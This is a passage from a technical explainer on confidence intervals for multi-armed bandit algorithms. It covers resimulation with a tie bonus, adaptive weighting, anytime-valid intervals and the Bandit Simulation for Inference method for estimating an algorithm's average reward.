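2. Estimate the means of the other arms and the variances of all arms from the data, and add a small bonus to the other arms' means.
3. Run the algorithm many times on normally distributed rewards with these means and variances, and record the first arm's average in each run.
4. Keep the proposed value if the average in the real data lies between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the simulated averages.
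5. Repeat for a grid of proposed values. The values kept form the 95% interval.

Step 2 includes the bonus because arms may be tied. Suppose two arms are equal, but the second arm's estimate is one standard error too low. In the simulation, the first arm leads too often and gets too many pulls, so its simulated averages vary too little. More data do not help, because the estimate is still likely to be off by about one standard error, which is enough to change which arm leads.

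Cho and colleagues tested this with two equal arms. The agent pulled each arm 500 times, then gave the remaining 4,000 pulls to the arm that was ahead. The error rate exceeded the nominal rate by up to 12 percentage points without the bonus and was close to nominal with it. For an arm with N pulls and a reward variance of 1, the bonus was ln(ln N)/√N, or about two standard errors at these sample sizes. It makes the rival arm look better, so the simulated agent pulls the first arm less and that arm's averages spread out more.

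Cho and colleagues prove that the error rate is at most nominal in large samples for three designs. In the first, the agent pulls two arms equally often and then commits to the leader. In the second, it uses upper confidence bounds. The third requires a single best arm and a rule that finds it quickly while always keeping some random exploration. The proof requires that a better rival arm never make the simulated averages less spread out, which they checked only for these designs.

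In tests with three arms and between 200 and 1,600 pulls, the coverage of nominal 90% intervals was similar to that of other large-sample methods. Each coverage rate came from 200 runs, so its standard error was about 2 percentage points. Building one interval for data from 1,000 people took about 40 seconds on a laptop, with a grid of 100 values and 100 simulations per value.

### Adaptive weights and intervals valid at every time

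Two other approaches give intervals for an arm's mean. One is adaptive weighting. The version that Vitor Hadad and colleagues published in 2021 uses the probability e with which the agent chose the arm at each step. Dividing a reward by e removes the bias but makes the variance of the result proportional to 1/e. Multiplying by √e then evens out the variances, which makes their total predictable and brings the estimate closer to a normal distribution. The method requires e to be above zero at every step, so it can't be used for the robot's second round.

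Anytime-valid intervals, also called time-uniform intervals, are meant to contain the true value at every sample size simultaneously. They are therefore safe however the agent decides when to stop pulling an arm, and they would have protected the robot that checked ten times. But they are wider than ordinary intervals. For normal rewards with a known variance, a standard construction extends at least 3.04 standard errors to either side for 95% coverage, which is at least 55% further than the 1.96 of an ordinary interval.

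In Cho and colleagues' simulations, rerunning the algorithm gave intervals up to 50% narrower than the best of these alternatives. The gain was largest for the worst arm, which the agent had pulled least. In data from 1,000 people who rated different wordings of ballot measures, intervals for the least popular wordings were up to 0.1 narrower on a scale from 0 to 1, but some intervals for the most popular wordings were up to 0.06 wider.

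If rewards drift, old data also go out of date. Sahu and Wells (2026) proved in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* that the agent must then keep pulling every arm to get narrow intervals for the current differences between arms, even if the same arm is always best.

### The value of the algorithm itself

A company deciding whether to reuse a bandit algorithm may care less about any one arm than about how much reward the algorithm collects while it learns. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) constructs intervals for this reward, measured as the expected average over T steps. This average depends on both the arms and the algorithm.

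The rewards from one run are a poor guide to how much results vary between runs. If the algorithm happens to settle on a bad arm, nearly all its rewards come from that arm, so an ordinary confidence interval is narrow and centred on the wrong value. The spread of rewards within the run does not show that another run might have settled on a better arm.

Their method, Bandit Simulation for Inference (BSI), has four steps.

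1. Estimate the parameters of each arm's reward distribution, such as its mean.
2. Run the algorithm for T steps in a simulator with these parameters, repeat this many times (20,000 in the experiments), and average the rewards. The result is the estimate.
3. Use the same runs to calculate how much the estimate would change if each parameter changed slightly.
4. Combine these sensitivities with the uncertainty of the parameters to get a standard error, and form an interval from the normal distribution.

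For an arm that pays 1 with probability μ and otherwise 0, the sensitivity in step 3 is

(1/T) Σₜ E[1{Aₜ = a} (1 + (Rₜ − μ)/(μ(1 − μ)) × Gₜ₊₁)],

where 1{Aₜ = a} is 1 if the agent pulls the arm at step t and 0 otherwise, Rₜ is the reward, and Gₜ₊₁ is the sum of all later rewards. The 1 inside the parentheses is the direct effect of a higher mean on the reward at that step. The rest is the indirect effect, since a better reward now changes which arms the agent pulls later.

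This works even for algorithms that jump from one arm to another, because the expected reward still changes smoothly. If corridor A becomes slightly better than B, the robot becomes slightly more likely to choose it for the second round. The target algorithm can also be one that nobody has run, as long as the data contain enough pulls of every arm.

The guarantee holds for large samples. If a fixed policy collected the data, the interval has its usual width. If the behaviour policy adapted, the parameter estimates need adaptive weights, every arm needs a minimum probability of being chosen, and the interval has to be wider. A 90% interval is then 1.5 times as wide as the usual formula gives for three arms with yes-or-no rewards, and twice as wide for three arms with normally distributed rewards of unknown variance.

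Both versions keep T fixed while the data grow. This suits a company that has years of records and wants to evaluate a one-week experiment. It suits the problem that motivated the paper less well, because there the data come from one run of the same algorithm and T is the length of that run. When two arms are tied, a longer run makes the estimates more precise, but it also makes the expected reward change more sharply around the tie at the same rate, so the straight-line approximation in step 4 may not improve.

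Praharaj and colleagues included such cases in their experiments, which used three arms, 500 steps and 1,000 repetitions. They found that nominal 90% intervals from BSI had reliable coverage, even without the extra width, while the coverage of standard methods was often well below 90%. The BSI intervals were generally wider. The comparison somewhat favors BSI, because the standard methods were designed for target policies that do not adapt.

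They also simulated a phone survey in Uganda, using the participation rates from a real trial of three payment schemes (63%, 77% and 72%). The data came from 250 random assignments, and the target was the participation rate that Thompson sampling would achieve over 250 steps. BSI had about nominal coverage, and all the other methods fell well short.

When the rewards do not follow a known family of distributions, the simulator uses normal rewards with the correct means. The resulting error is at most twice the algorithm's largest possible regret per step. Praharaj and colleagues did not include an allowance for this error in the intervals in their experiments, and coverage was still good. They think the approach could extend to Markov decision processes, but their proofs cover only bandits. With several states, the simulator would also need transition probabilities for every state and action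 that the algorithm might reach.
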